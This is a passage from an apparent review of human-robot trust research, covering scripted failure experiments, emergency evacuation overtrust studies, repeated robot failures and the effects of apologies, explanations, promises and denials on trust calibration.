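This pattern weakens the case for the perfect automation schema in these tasks. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* describes the belief that machines are perfect as common among people who have not yet seen a machine work. If participants had held that belief here, they should have first rated the robots well above the humans on competence. Instead, they rated Navel slightly below the human and the four-legged robot only 0.2 points above the soldier. However, participants in both experiments gave their first ratings after their partner had succeeded once. That success may have raised their opinion of the human to the level they already expected of the robot.

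The starting-point explanation was also proposed after the results were known, and none of these experiments set people's expectations on purpose. A direct test would describe human and robot partners as experts to some participants and as beginners to others, then have every partner make the same mistake. If starting levels explain the Delft result, human and robot "experts" should lose about the same amount of trust, and more than the "beginners".

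### Other reasons for the disagreement

The kind of failure alone can't explain the conflicting results. All these experiments included a failure that looked like a lack of ability, yet between them they found a greater loss of trust in the robot, a greater loss of trust in the human, and no difference.

The setting might matter, since the Air Force robot lost more trust in the laboratory and the human lost more online. A robot's failure could be more striking when the robot is in the room, although Navel was also in the room and the human still lost more trust in that study. The Air Force's online players also had less at stake, with $25 in their accounts instead of $50, and came from a different pool of participants.

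People may also have lent NAO more money because it was in the room with them. The robot sat on a desk beside the participant, moving and talking, while the human partner went to another room and had no further contact with the participant. The robot's presence may have made people more generous to it, whatever they thought about machines in general.

Only the Air Force's online experiment measured the perfect automation schema. Participants who scored higher on all-or-none thinking saw the robot as significantly less benevolent after it let them down. This supports the idea that the belief matters, but the schema is about performance, so it is odd that the effect appeared in judgments of benevolence. According to the discussion in Alarcon's report, the schema also predicted changes in ability ratings, but only the benevolence effect appears in the results section.

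The other experiments could reveal the belief only in group averages, where it would be easy to miss if few people hold it. Suppose every participant loses 1 point of trust after a human's mistake. After a robot's mistake, the one participant in five who thinks in all-or-none terms loses 2 points, and everyone else loses 1. Trust then falls by an average of 1.2 points after a robot's mistake and 1 point after a human's. If individual losses have a standard deviation of about 1 point, an experiment would need nearly 400 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, and the Delft and patrol experiments had 20 and 22.

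### What a scripted human partner can show

Scripts let researchers give both partners the same words and the same mistake, so that any difference comes from how people see a human or a robot. This requires removing much of what a human partner normally does. The person giving instructions in Delft paused before answering, as Navel did, and took questions only at fixed points. In the patrol experiment, participants could hear the guide but not reply. On average, they rated the soldier only 2.71 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 2.20 for the robot.

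An ordinary colleague might notice that the builder looked puzzled, then go back and correct the last step before the figure was finished. A mistake corrected that way would reduce trust little, if at all. These experiments can show whether people judge a robot more harshly than a person working under a robot's limits, but not whether replacing a real colleague with a robot would raise or lower a team's trust.

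Some of the robot's limits were also impossible to copy. Navel sometimes failed to hear people, who had to speak up or repeat themselves. This may have lowered their trust in the robot before the planned mistake. If so, its poor microphone accounts for part of the difference in starting levels of trust.

The few comments from the Delft builders suggest that they responded differently to the human's mistake and the robot's. Some teased or scolded the human, with remarks such as "You totally forgot the block!" Guo interprets the teasing as a friendly way of holding someone to account. The builders were more likely to ask Navel how it had missed the block or why it thought the mistake was its fault. None of the four studies measured teammate-likeness, so they don't show whether a partner that people tease seems more like a teammate than one they question.

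The experiments also don't show which partner people trusted too much. After an apology and a third figure without mistakes, the Delft builders were still less willing to rely on Navel (4.92) than on the human (5.70), although both had given the same instructions. If both partners were equally likely to get a fourth figure right, that gap would mean the builders' trust was poorly calibrated. But the script determined when the partners made mistakes, so their records can't be used to judge how reliable either would be without it.

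## Emergency simulations in which people follow robots that have already erred

In most of the experiments so far, people lost a few seconds, some points or a little money when a robot made a mistake. Researchers have also staged emergencies in which following an unreliable robot appears dangerous. Many people followed the robot anyway, sometimes minutes after watching it get lost. Experiments at the Georgia Institute of Technology compared faulty robots with flawless ones, but two later studies at the University of California, Merced, apparently did not.

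### Smoke in the hallway

Paul Robinette and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments, which the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) describes in *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). Volunteers, most of them college students, followed a brightly coloured robot to a conference room. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. The main experiment had 26 participants. For half of them, the robot went into the wrong room and drove in two circles before it reached the conference room.

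The volunteers then closed the door, completed a survey and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit in red and pointing with two white arms. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway with exit signs that they had come in by.

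All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it get lost. Robinette had expected those 13 to ignore it.

This experiment included a group whose robot made no errors, but everyone in both groups followed the robot, so an effect of the errors is hard to see. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least five of the 13 people with the faulty robot had refused to follow it. By the usual 95 percent standard, the result is compatible with about one person in five refusing a robot they have seen get lost. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* reports that in a later experiment, with a real robot and an unexpected smoke alarm, 95 percent of participants followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit.

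The Georgia Tech researchers then tried more obvious faults on another 16 people. For several of them, the robot stopped moving on the way in, and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another version, the robot directed people to a dark room with furniture in the way during the emergency itself. Of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit, according to R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016). All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, which means that only 11 of the 16 in the follow-ups did.

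If the faults made no difference, all five exceptions would fall among those 16 people by chance only about once in 200 times. But the follow-ups were exploratory and combined several kinds of fault. GTRI reports that people questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself.

### Choosing a guide through a maze

A robot's earlier failure had a much clearer effect in two online experiments by the same group. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) had people escape a maze-like simulated office building. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. The good robot led them out within 30 seconds. The slow robot explored many routes and took about 90 seconds. The failed robot went to a corner far from the exit and stopped. Each robot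 performed the same way in both rounds.

In the first experiment, participants could earn a $1 bonus per round, which began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. In the second, they had 60 seconds to escape an emergency and "survive". The table covers only the 90 people in each experiment who chose the robot in the first round, and combines the slow and failed robots because the two had similar effects.

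| Second round | After a good robot | After a slow or failed robot |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus: used the robot again | 25 of 30 (83%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Bonus: said they trusted it | 24 of 30 (80%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Emergency: used the robot again | 29 of 30 (97%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Emergency: said they trusted it | 27 of 30 (90%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |

Bad guidance from the robot lowered trust in both experiments, but it significantly reduced use of the robot only in the emergency version. Use was 13 percentage points lower after bad guidance in the bonus version and 47 points lower in the emergency version. The difference between these effects is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

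In the bonus version, 12 of the 20 people who used a robot they didn't trust after a bad first round said they were curious. Others thought that even a poor guide was better than none. In the emergency version, however, about half of people survived without a robot, according to the instructions. In a Beta model that starts with one success and one failure, someone with no initial idea how good the robot is would put its reliability at one in three after seeing it fail once, so going alone would be the better choice for that person.

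In pilot tests, some participants did not notice that their robot guide had failed. One robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. Others didn't understand that a robot repeatedly bumping into a wall was stuck. The researchers dropped these failures from the main experiments, so the robots' mistakes there were easier to recognise than many real ones would be.

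The maze and the smoke-filled building differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results. In the maze, the robot failed at the same job it would have to do next, and people lost their bonus or their simulated lives as a result. In the building, the robot wasted a little time on the way to the conference room but still got people there. Maze participants also had to make an explicit choice before each round, while volunteers in the building met a robot already giving directions.

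### Into the fire

Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) explain in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* that physical emergencies are difficult and costly to stage. Researchers at Merced therefore used virtual reality for a study published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. The robot in that study led people towards the danger, so following it was harder to justify than following the robot in the Georgia Tech hallway.

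홍 (2026) reports in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* that about 300 students took part. They started in a virtual copy of the real laboratory, accurate down to a red stapler on a desk. During the simulated fire, a device around the neck gave off the smell of smoke and a heater blew hot air. During the simulated shooting, students heard screams and breaking glass.

In simulated emergencies, a robot that had already taken two wrong turns and admitted its mistakes announced the danger and told participants to follow it. Fifty-nine percent of them followed it past safe exits or hiding places towards the flames or gunfire. The share was 69 percent with a humanoid robot and 49 percent with a less human-looking one. When the robot shut down instead of giving directions, all participants escaped or hid.

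*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, an earlier description of the method by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, divides participants into three groups. One has a humanoid guide, another has a less human-looking guide, and the third has a robot that says it will power down and then goes inert. If the 2026 study kept this design, the people who all sought safety were a separate group, and the contrast shows that the robot's directions drew people into danger they would otherwise have avoided.

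The guide in that design makes two obvious navigation errors for every participant, so there is no flawless robot for comparison. Since 59 percent still followed it, the errors did not stop most people from following, but the design can't show whether they had any effect. A robot that had never got lost might have led 59 percent of people towards the fire, or 95 percent. The physical evacuation, in which 95 percent followed the robot, can't serve as the comparison because that robot led people to a distant exit rather than into danger.

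The difference between the two robots is also a calibration problem. Both had the same record of wrong turns, so nothing people had seen justified following one more than the other. If about 100 students met each robot, the 95 percent interval for the 20-point gap runs from about 7 to 33 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but appearance probably affected people's behavior.

### Random advice about whom to kill

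In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested a robot that warned people it could be wrong and then gave random advice. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. After the robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Each person completed 12 trials, and the robot disagreed in half of all trials, whether or not the first answer was right.

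The first experiment had 135 participants in a laboratory, and the second had 423 online.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when it agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were correct after disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People rarely changed their answers when the robot agreed, so across all trials its advice lowered accuracy from about 72 to 63 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 53 percent online. In the laboratory, people's decisions did not differ significantly between a robot that was physically present and one on a screen. Online, people changed their answers 67.9 percent of the time for a humanoid and 65.1 percent for a machine that gave its verdict in a text box, a much smaller gap than in the virtual fire and shooting.

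But this robot did not make visible mistakes. Participants never learned which answers were right, so they could judge the robot only by its warning and its pattern of disagreement. The pattern was weak evidence, because a person who is right 72 percent of the time and a robot that is right 90 percent of the time, erring independently, would agree on only about eight of the 12 trials. They would agree on six or fewer about one time in six, so participants could not conclude from six disagreements that the robot was guessing.

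The experiment also had no group with an accurate robot and no group without the warning. It shows that people relied heavily on advice they had no good reason to believe, despite the warning, but we can't tell whether the warning made them more cautious.

### Stress and social ties

The Merced researchers argue that extreme stress narrows what people see and consider, and makes them want to stay close to others. A person who regards the robot as a well-meaning companion may then cling to it. Students who liked the robot more were more likely to follow it into danger, which fits this account. But people who like robots may also differ in other ways, such as how capable they think robots are.

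Stress alone can't explain the result, because the people whose robot shut down faced the same emergency and all found safety. Stress could still make people depend on a guide when they have one. In the drone task, people also yielded to a robot without time pressure, since they could look at the final image for as long as they liked. In the maze, a countdown and the threat of "death" went along with a stronger reaction to failure, but players at home were probably under much less stress than people in a smoke-filled building.

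None of these experiments varied stress on its own. A direct test would send people through the same building with the same faulty robot and tell half of them that the alarm was a drill.

### Authority and hidden knowledge

GTRI suggests that the guide robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. Colin Holbrook, who leads the Merced laboratory, says in UC Merced's *How I AI* that people may feel less responsible for a decision when the robot is "in charge". The visitors at the Hertfordshire house who obeyed odd requests also talked mostly about following instructions.

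Authority doesn't easily explain the gap between the humanoid and the other robot, since both had the same role. People also don't always defer to a robot when others are around. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* mentions earlier simulations in which people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions.

People may also follow the robot because they think it knows something they don't, a possibility that Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018) raise in *Overtrust in the Robotic Age*. A guide robot might, for instance, have access to a building's smoke detectors. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that people were more likely to follow a robot away from a simulated crowd when it explained its directions, which suggests that they weren't merely obeying it.

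The drone experiments provide the most detailed evidence on this point. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Those who rated the robot higher relative to themselves changed their answers more often. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people yielded at least partly because they thought the robot was competent. But participants rated the robot's intelligence after the task, so those who had given in several times might have called it intelligent to justify doing so.

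Confidence ratings also suggest that people who switched answers had changed their minds and were not merely obeying. In the laboratory, their confidence averaged 49 out of 100 in their first answer and 48 in their second. If they had still believed the first answer, they should have been much less confident in the second.

If people do believe the robot has better information, following it can be reasonable even after it has made mistakes. Suppose exactly one of two exits is safe, and a person thinks the marked exit is the safe one with probability *m*. A robot that picks the safe exit with probability *r* points to the other one. The odds that the marked exit is safe are then

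*m* / (1 − *m*) × (1 − *r*) / *r*

These odds fall below 1 to 1 when *r* is greater than *m*, so the person should follow the robot if its reliability exceeds their own confidence in the marked exit. Someone who is 80 percent sure of that exit should follow a robot they consider 90 percent reliable, but not once they consider it only 70 percent reliable. If smoke has lowered *m* to 50 percent, they should follow the robot at either level of reliability.

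At Georgia Tech, the way back to the marked exit led through the smoke. Volunteers may have considered the robot less reliable after its detour and still followed it to avoid the smoke, so their behaviour is weak evidence of over-reliance. That explanation is less convincing for people who headed for a dark room with furniture in the way. It is also weak for the Merced shooting scenario, where participants in the 2023 design could see simulated bystanders escape through nearby exits. Anyone who saw them should have been nearly certain that those exits were safe, and a robot that had just got lost twice was unlikely to offer better guidance.

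### Whether people believed in the danger

Participants may also follow a robot because they assume the experiment requires it, or because they don't believe they could get hurt. The Merced researchers tried to prevent this. In the procedure Holbrook and colleagues describe, the robot tells people they can go anywhere, lets them explore for two minutes and explains that they can leave through any visible exit. It also says a separate program chooses which events occur.

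*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* found that people chose similar exits, took similar times and reported similar trust in matched virtual and physical evacuations. This makes it less likely that the headset explains the results. But the physical evacuation was also an experiment, so the match doesn't show that people would behave the same way in a real fire.

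When the robot shut down, everyone looked for safety, which suggests that they took the danger seriously. But the shutdown also removed an instruction they might have felt obliged to follow. Researchers could test for this sense of obligation by giving another group the same directions over a loudspeaker. If as many people walked towards the flames, their behaviour would have more to do with obeying instructions than with trusting a robot.

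## Repeated failures and what the robot says about them

People who work with a robot for long will usually see it fail more than once. Repeated failures can reveal a pattern, such as trouble with one kind of piece, that helps a partner decide what to check. But people may also just get used to the robot's mistakes, and researchers can't easily distinguish this from learning the pattern by using a trust questionnaire. An apology from the robot can also raise trust, whether or not the robot is likely to do better next time.

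### The same failure three times, or three different ones

In the Melbourne puzzle experiment, each person solved six puzzles with the robot, which failed once in each of the second, fourth and sixth. For 18 people, it failed the same way each time, by either freezing, misplacing a triangle or failing to grasp a piece. The other 36 saw all three types of failure, in varying order.

Average trust fell by about one point on the 7-point scale after the first failure, then changed little. It rose slightly after a second failure of the same kind and fell slightly after a second failure of a different kind. After the third failure, trust in both groups was close to its level after the first.

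Tabatabaei and colleagues report in their abstract that trust and perceived intelligence fell less when the same failure recurred than when the failures varied. Their tests support only part of this. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.36). The mixed-failure group rated the robot as less intelligent after the second failure, but the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.049, judging from the test statistic) and had disappeared by the third. This is weak evidence because the researchers compared two ratings at two points and only one result was significant, just under the threshold. However, with groups of 18 and 36, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more at any one point, so it could have missed a moderate effect on trust.

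The flat ratings after the first failure fit the robot's record. When people filled in the questionnaires, the robot had failed one of eight placements, then two of 16, then three of 24. Someone keeping an accurate tally would have estimated the same 87.5 percent success rate each time, but with more confidence. The 95 percent interval for the failure rate shrinks from 0.3–53 percent after the first failure to 3–32 percent after the third.

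People could also have learned which placements to check. The robot placed its pieces in a fixed order, normally the square, the two small triangles and the parallelogram. When it froze, it was always on the second piece. Misplacements always happened on the third, and failed grasps on the fourth. Someone whose robot had only grasping failures saw it fail with three of six parallelograms and none of the other 18 pieces. If every placement were equally likely to fail, all three failures would fall at the same point in the order only about 4 percent of the time, so that person had some reason to watch the fourth piece more closely.

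The trust questionnaire covered only overall impressions, so it could not show whether anyone had noticed this. Asking people to predict each placement would have been a better test. Suppose the grasping pattern continues for six more puzzles. One person gives every placement an 87.5 percent chance of success. Another gives the first three pieces in each puzzle a 100 percent chance and the last a 50 percent chance, which also averages 87.5 percent. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the average squared gap between the stated chance and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The first person scores 0.109, and the second scores 0.063 because only that person has learned something about when the robot fails.

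The order of mild and severe failures may also matter. Participants ranked misplaced pieces and failed grasps as more severe than freezing, and trust depended on the severity of both the latest failure and the one before it. Tabatabaei and colleagues conclude that a severe failure damages trust more after a mild one, because people have come to expect only minor trouble. However, the effect of one failure's severity did not depend significantly on the severity of the other (*p* = 0.19).

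### Admitting a failure

Each participant saw the robot fail three times and respond differently each time. After one failure, it said nothing. After another, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to make any fixes. After the remaining one, it named the failure and apologised, and it also corrected the mistake if it had misplaced or failed to grasp a piece.

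When the robot had misplaced or failed to grasp a piece, people trusted it significantly more if it admitted the mistake, vaguely or specifically, than if it said nothing. Trust did not differ significantly between the two kinds of admission. When the robot had frozen, neither kind made a significant difference (all *p* > 0.18), though Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that admitting a freeze lowered trust by drawing attention to it.

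Some of the extra trust was probably justified. If a robot gets a share *r* of its tasks right at the first attempt and corrects a share *c* of its failures, the share it eventually gets right is

*r* + (1 − *r*)*c*

A robot that succeeds 90 percent of the time and corrects 60 percent of its failures ends up succeeding 96 percent of the time. Seeing a robot correct a mistake is therefore a reason to trust it more than a robot that continues without correcting its mistakes.

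The vague admission helped people see where to look, although it didn't correct anything. Without it, one participant felt "very lost and unsure whether to help or not", and another blamed their own analysis of the puzzle when the robot misplaced a piece. Over the whole session, only one of the 22 placements the robot made without admitting a failure involved one, compared with one in eight placements overall. A real robot would also raise false alarms, which would make its admissions less useful.

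The result for freezing fits this explanation, because the robot recovered by itself and left nothing to check or fix. But freezing was also the mildest failure, so there may have been little trust to restore.

The experiment can't show which part of the full response mattered most, because the robot explained, apologised and usually made a correction together. Participants disagreed about the vague admission. Some liked solving the problem with the robot, while others thought it was passing its work on to them.

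### Recovery while the errors continue

In *Do Mistakes Matter?*, Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024) found that trust could recover even though a robot kept making mistakes. Ten younger adults (median age 26) lay in a hospital bed while a robot wiped shaving cream off one leg with a wet cloth. In a separate task, a robot arm fed them with a spoon. Nine older adults (median age 83) did only the feeding task, because the researchers couldn't move the bed and camera equipment to their independent living facility.

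Each task had nine trials in three sets of three. The first set had no errors, and the other two had three errors between them, in random order. The bathing robot might stop early, smear cream on the mattress, or press down on the person's leg until the researchers stopped it. The feeding robot might bring an empty spoon, tilt the spoon out of reach, drop food on the person, or fling it at them. Participants completed a trust questionnaire after each set.

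The younger adults' ratings of the bathing robot's reliability, understandability and technical competence fell after the first errors, then rose almost to their original level even though the errors continued. For the feeding robot, the same ratings fell and stayed low.

The bathing robot's record does not justify the recovery. No set could contain more than two errors, so the robot had completed four or five of its six trials correctly by the second questionnaire and six of nine by the third. Its success rate had therefore stayed at 67 percent or fallen from 83 to 67 percent, while its reliability ratings rose. The feeding robot's lasting drop fits its record better.

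The participants also had little chance to learn when the bathing robot would fail, because each of its three errors occurred once, at random. They may instead have learned that the errors did them no harm, which would give them reason to worry less but not to rate the robot as more reliable. Wald and colleagues suggest that the bathing errors seemed less severe than the feeding errors. Another possibility is that only the first error came as a shock.

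People can also know accurately how often a robot makes errors and still tolerate them. In an earlier study that Wald and colleagues cite, people with motor impairments said they would accept errors from a feeding robot up to 30 percent of the time. Someone who knows that a robot spills every fourth spoonful may still prefer it to waiting for a caregiver.

Older adults' trust in the feeding robot didn't change significantly. When the researchers asked whether the robot had performed as expected, four of the nine older adults mentioned an error, compared with eight of the nine younger adults. Some older adults may not have noticed the errors or may not have seen them as failures. Of the older adults' comments about using or buying the robot, 83 percent were about something other than its performance, such as the loss of human contact, compared with 52 percent of the younger adults' comments.

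This doesn't establish an effect of age, because the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in how much trust changed. None of the older adults had worked with robots before, while half of the younger ones had, so any difference could be due to experience rather than age. The samples were also very small. The researchers ran 36 tests, comparing four ratings across three pairs of sets for each of three combinations of task and age group. If errors had no effect, about two of these tests would still be significant by chance.

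### Longer experience and robots that improve

Trust can also grow over several sessions with a robot that doesn't improve. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe an experiment by Alzahrani and others in which a NAO robot made errors at a constant rate. Participants reported more trust in it over time, smiled more, and varied the pitch of their voices less.

Growing trust in such a robot is not necessarily a mistake, because people may have underestimated it at first. In the Beta model, a person who starts with totals of 5 successes and 5 failures has a trust of 0.50. After 40 tasks with a robot that is 80 percent reliable, the totals are 37 and 13, and trust is 0.74. The person's estimate has become more accurate although the robot hasn't improved. If the person had started at 0.90, rising trust would have made the estimate less accurate.

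Old mistakes become a poor guide to a robot's current reliability when it is still in training, like the household robots whose human teachers Aliasghari and colleagues studied in 2021. Suppose a robot gets 12 of its first 20 tasks right, 15 of the next 20 and 18 of the last 20. Its overall success rate is 75 percent, but its recent rate is 90 percent, so a teacher who gives every task equal weight will underestimate it. Counting only the last 20 tasks gives an estimate that is closer on average but less certain, since 18 successes in 20 are compatible with a reliability anywhere from 68 to 99 percent.

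Rising trust in an improving robot could mean that the teacher has noticed the improvement or has stopped minding the mistakes. A comparison group whose robot never improves would help separate these explanations. If trust rises as much in that group, the robot's progress is probably not the cause.

Two studies of longer use provide better evidence that people learn how a machine behaves. Tabatabaei and colleagues report that professional dancers first found a robot unpredictable, then came to trust it as they got better at anticipating its peculiar movements. In the other, logistics professionals came to trust an AI planning system whose suggestions remained imperfect. They learned what it was likely to suggest and made small adjustments.

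The planners needed some idea of how a plan tends to be wrong in order to adjust it, so they had probably learned something more useful than an overall success rate. They and the dancers were also experts in their own work, and could judge a machine's output better than a student new to both the robot and the puzzle. However, the planning system was software rather than a robot, and people who keep using a machine for months may be those who found it most useful.

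### Ways of repairing trust

Trust repair is what a robot says or does to regain trust after a failure. *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) distinguishes apologies, denials, explanations and promises. Other researchers have tested corrections and compensation. These responses differ in what a partner could learn from them about the robot's later work, as these invented examples show.

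| Response | Example | What it could tell a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I dropped the part." | The robot noticed this failure |
| Explanation | "My gripper slips on wet parts." | Which parts to check |
| Promise | "I won't drop the next one." | The fault may be gone |
| Correction | The robot picks up the part and tries again. | It can recover from some failures |
| Compensation | The robot gives the partner its points. | Its failures will cost the partner less |
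| Denial | "You handed me the wrong part." | The robot may not be at fault |

What a robot says after a failure should change a partner's estimate of its reliability only if a reliable robot is more likely to say it than an unreliable one. If every robot apologises after every failure, an apology gives the partner no information about how often the robot will fail, although it can still make the partner feel better about the robot.

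Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, tested four ways for a robot to repair trust after repeated failures. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes, and each person received only one type of response: an apology, an explanation, a promise or a denial.

No response fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after the repeated mistakes, and denials did worst throughout. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well. They restored people's belief in the robot's good will, but not in its ability or integrity.

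Esterwood and Robert treat the incomplete recovery as a problem, partly because people may stop giving a robot the chance to do better. For trust to be calibrated, though, the ability ratings should stay lower, because three failures are evidence against the robot's ability and an apology doesn't change that. It would be more worrying if what the robot said had fully restored those ratings. Esterwood says that a robot should master a task before it tries to repair trust.

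Even the average effect of repair is small. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes Esterwood and Robert's meta-analysis of 22 experiments, with 3,763 people, that compared repair with no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood calls the overall effect too small to be "practically meaningful". If the effect was 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered small, a robot that attempted repair would be rated higher than one that didn't in only 56 percent of paired comparisons.

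The stronger result in the puzzle experiment is consistent with this. One of the robot's two admissions usually came with a correction, and both helped people finish the puzzle. Averaging many experiments can also hide the difference between a useful explanation and a poor excuse.

#### Explanations

Explanations could improve calibration more than apologies, because people can learn from them when a failure is likely to recur. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by LeMasurier and others in which specific explanations restored trust better than general ones. But an explanation can raise trust even when it gives people reason to trust the robot less. In the patrol experiment by Kox and colleagues, participants rated the guide's ability, good will and integrity higher after it attributed its failure to a weak sensor, even though that sensor would be just as likely to miss the next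 explosive.

A better test would measure whether people use what the robot tells them. If it explains that its gripper slips on wet parts, people should check the wet parts more often and the dry parts less. If they check both less often, the explanation has reassured them without improving their judgment.

#### Promises

A robot's promise to do better can raise trust at first but lower it if the robot fails again. In an experiment by Karli and others, which Tabatabaei and colleagues cite, such a promise increased trust more than an explanation did. Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Broken Promise?*, ran an online study in which the robot's repeated failures were mismatches between verbal and non-verbal information. Breaking a promise led to significantly lower trust than giving a general apology. Tabatabaei and colleagues say the broken promise was compared with no response,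 but Nesset and colleagues, in their own summary, compare it with the apology. It is therefore less clear whether a broken promise lowers trust more than silence does.

A simple calculation suggests that the extra loss of trust has more to do with honesty than performance. Suppose a robot with the fault fails 20 percent of the time and a repaired one fails 2 percent of the time. After the robot promises to improve, its partner thinks there is an even chance that the fault is gone, so the partner expects a failure rate of 11 percent. When the robot fails again, the chance that the fault is gone drops to 9 percent, and the expected failure rate rises to about 18 percent. That is still slightly better than the 20 percent the partner would expect from a robot that had only apologised. If people still trust the robot that broke its promise less, they may have concluded that they can't believe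 what it says.

That conclusion could improve calibration, because people should ignore promises that don't predict performance. But it would be harmful if it also led them to ignore the robot's accurate warnings.

#### Corrections, compensation and denials

According to Tabatabaei and colleagues, Lane and others found that a robot restored trust better by correcting its mistakes without asking than by waiting for permission or doing nothing. In another experiment they cite, people trusted a robot more when it attempted a repair, even imperfectly, than when it did nothing. The extra trust is reasonable if such attempts often succeed, but if they mostly fail, it may lead people to stop checking work that still needs their attention.

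Compensation worked best in *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly failed its partner. Compensation increased trust and willingness to work with the robot again, and reduced discomfort. It doesn't make the next failure less likely, but it can reduce what the person loses when the robot fails, so they could reasonably use the robot more often without raising their estimate of its reliability.

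The evidence on denials is mixed. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), a denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation, which fits Esterwood and Robert's result. But in *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), denying a mistake helped restore trust, as did justifying it or promising to do better. A denial may work when people aren't sure who caused the failure, but a robot that uses that uncertainty to avoid blame will make their trust less accurate.

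*Would You Trust Me Now?* found that people who trust others readily were more receptive to apologies. If they also tend to trust robots too much, apologies could have the strongest effect on those who least need reassurance.

### Sad faces and spoken apologies

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) measured trust before and after a robot's apology. Thirty people at Virginia Tech worked with a four-legged robot with an arm and a screen that served as its face. It fetched foam bricks for a wall and, in a separate task, reported how many bricks remained in storage. It showed a happy face when it succeeded, and when it failed it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

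| Average trust, from 0 to 100 | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Share of the loss recovered | 44% | 38% |

Every participant received the apology, so we can't tell how much trust would have recovered without it. Their trust ratings may have risen simply because the shock of the failure had worn off.

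The apology also raised ratings of the robot's warmth more than ratings of its competence. In the brick-fetching task, warmth returned to the high 70s, but competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. Even this smaller rise is hard to justify, since the robot had done nothing new to show that it could fetch the right brick.

People were less generous when deciding whether to give the robot another task. Ninety percent would give it one after one failure, but only 63 percent after two. Some of those who refused said two errors in two simple tasks showed the robot wasn't reliable enough. Those still willing said its apology and clear admission of failure justified another try.

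The apology didn't work for everyone, and trust fell further after the first one among the five people with the most negative attitudes to robots. Some of them said that on a noisy building site, immediate action would be worth more than an apology. The apology had little effect on the five most positive people. With only five people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

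Shill, Hakim and Dey (2024) report a more enthusiastic response in *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality*. A NAO robot answered ten easy questions, such as how many sides a triangle has, and got some wrong by design. It admitted each error and apologised. Afterwards, 84 percent of participants said this had increased their trust, and 84 percent were willing to recommend robots for high-stakes work.

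No group met a robot that made the same errors without admitting them, so the study can't show that the apologies caused the increase. It is also unclear how many people answered. The study had 94 participants, but percentages such as 32.3 and 83.9 are possible with 31 answers and not with 94. If people did become more willing to recommend robots for high-stakes work after one got simple facts wrong, their trust became less accurate.

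People's stated opinions of a robot's voice may not match how they act. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair*, people playing a game behaved as if they trusted a robot with a modern synthetic voice more than one with the standard robot voice, but their questionnaire answers showed the opposite. A trust repair that improves questionnaire answers might therefore have little effect on how much people rely on the robot, or might change their reliance without their noticing.

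### A robot that fails without a script

Most of these robots made planned mistakes and gave prepared responses. But in *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration*, a small mobile robot called Misty worked without a hidden operator and had to handle real misunderstandings. Participants talked with it to work out who had taken a missing robot and where that robot was. One version of Misty answered questions and checked in briefly after long silences. The other also offered encouragement, acknowledged frustration and suggested ways to proceed.

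The main analysis covered 24 people. Communication broke down in 25 percent of exchanges with the plain version and 22 percent with the responsive one, and people solved 60 and 66 percent of the tasks correctly. Neither difference was statistically significant. Yet people gave the responsive robot an average reliability score of 65 out of 100, compared with 40 for the plain one (*p* = 0.012).

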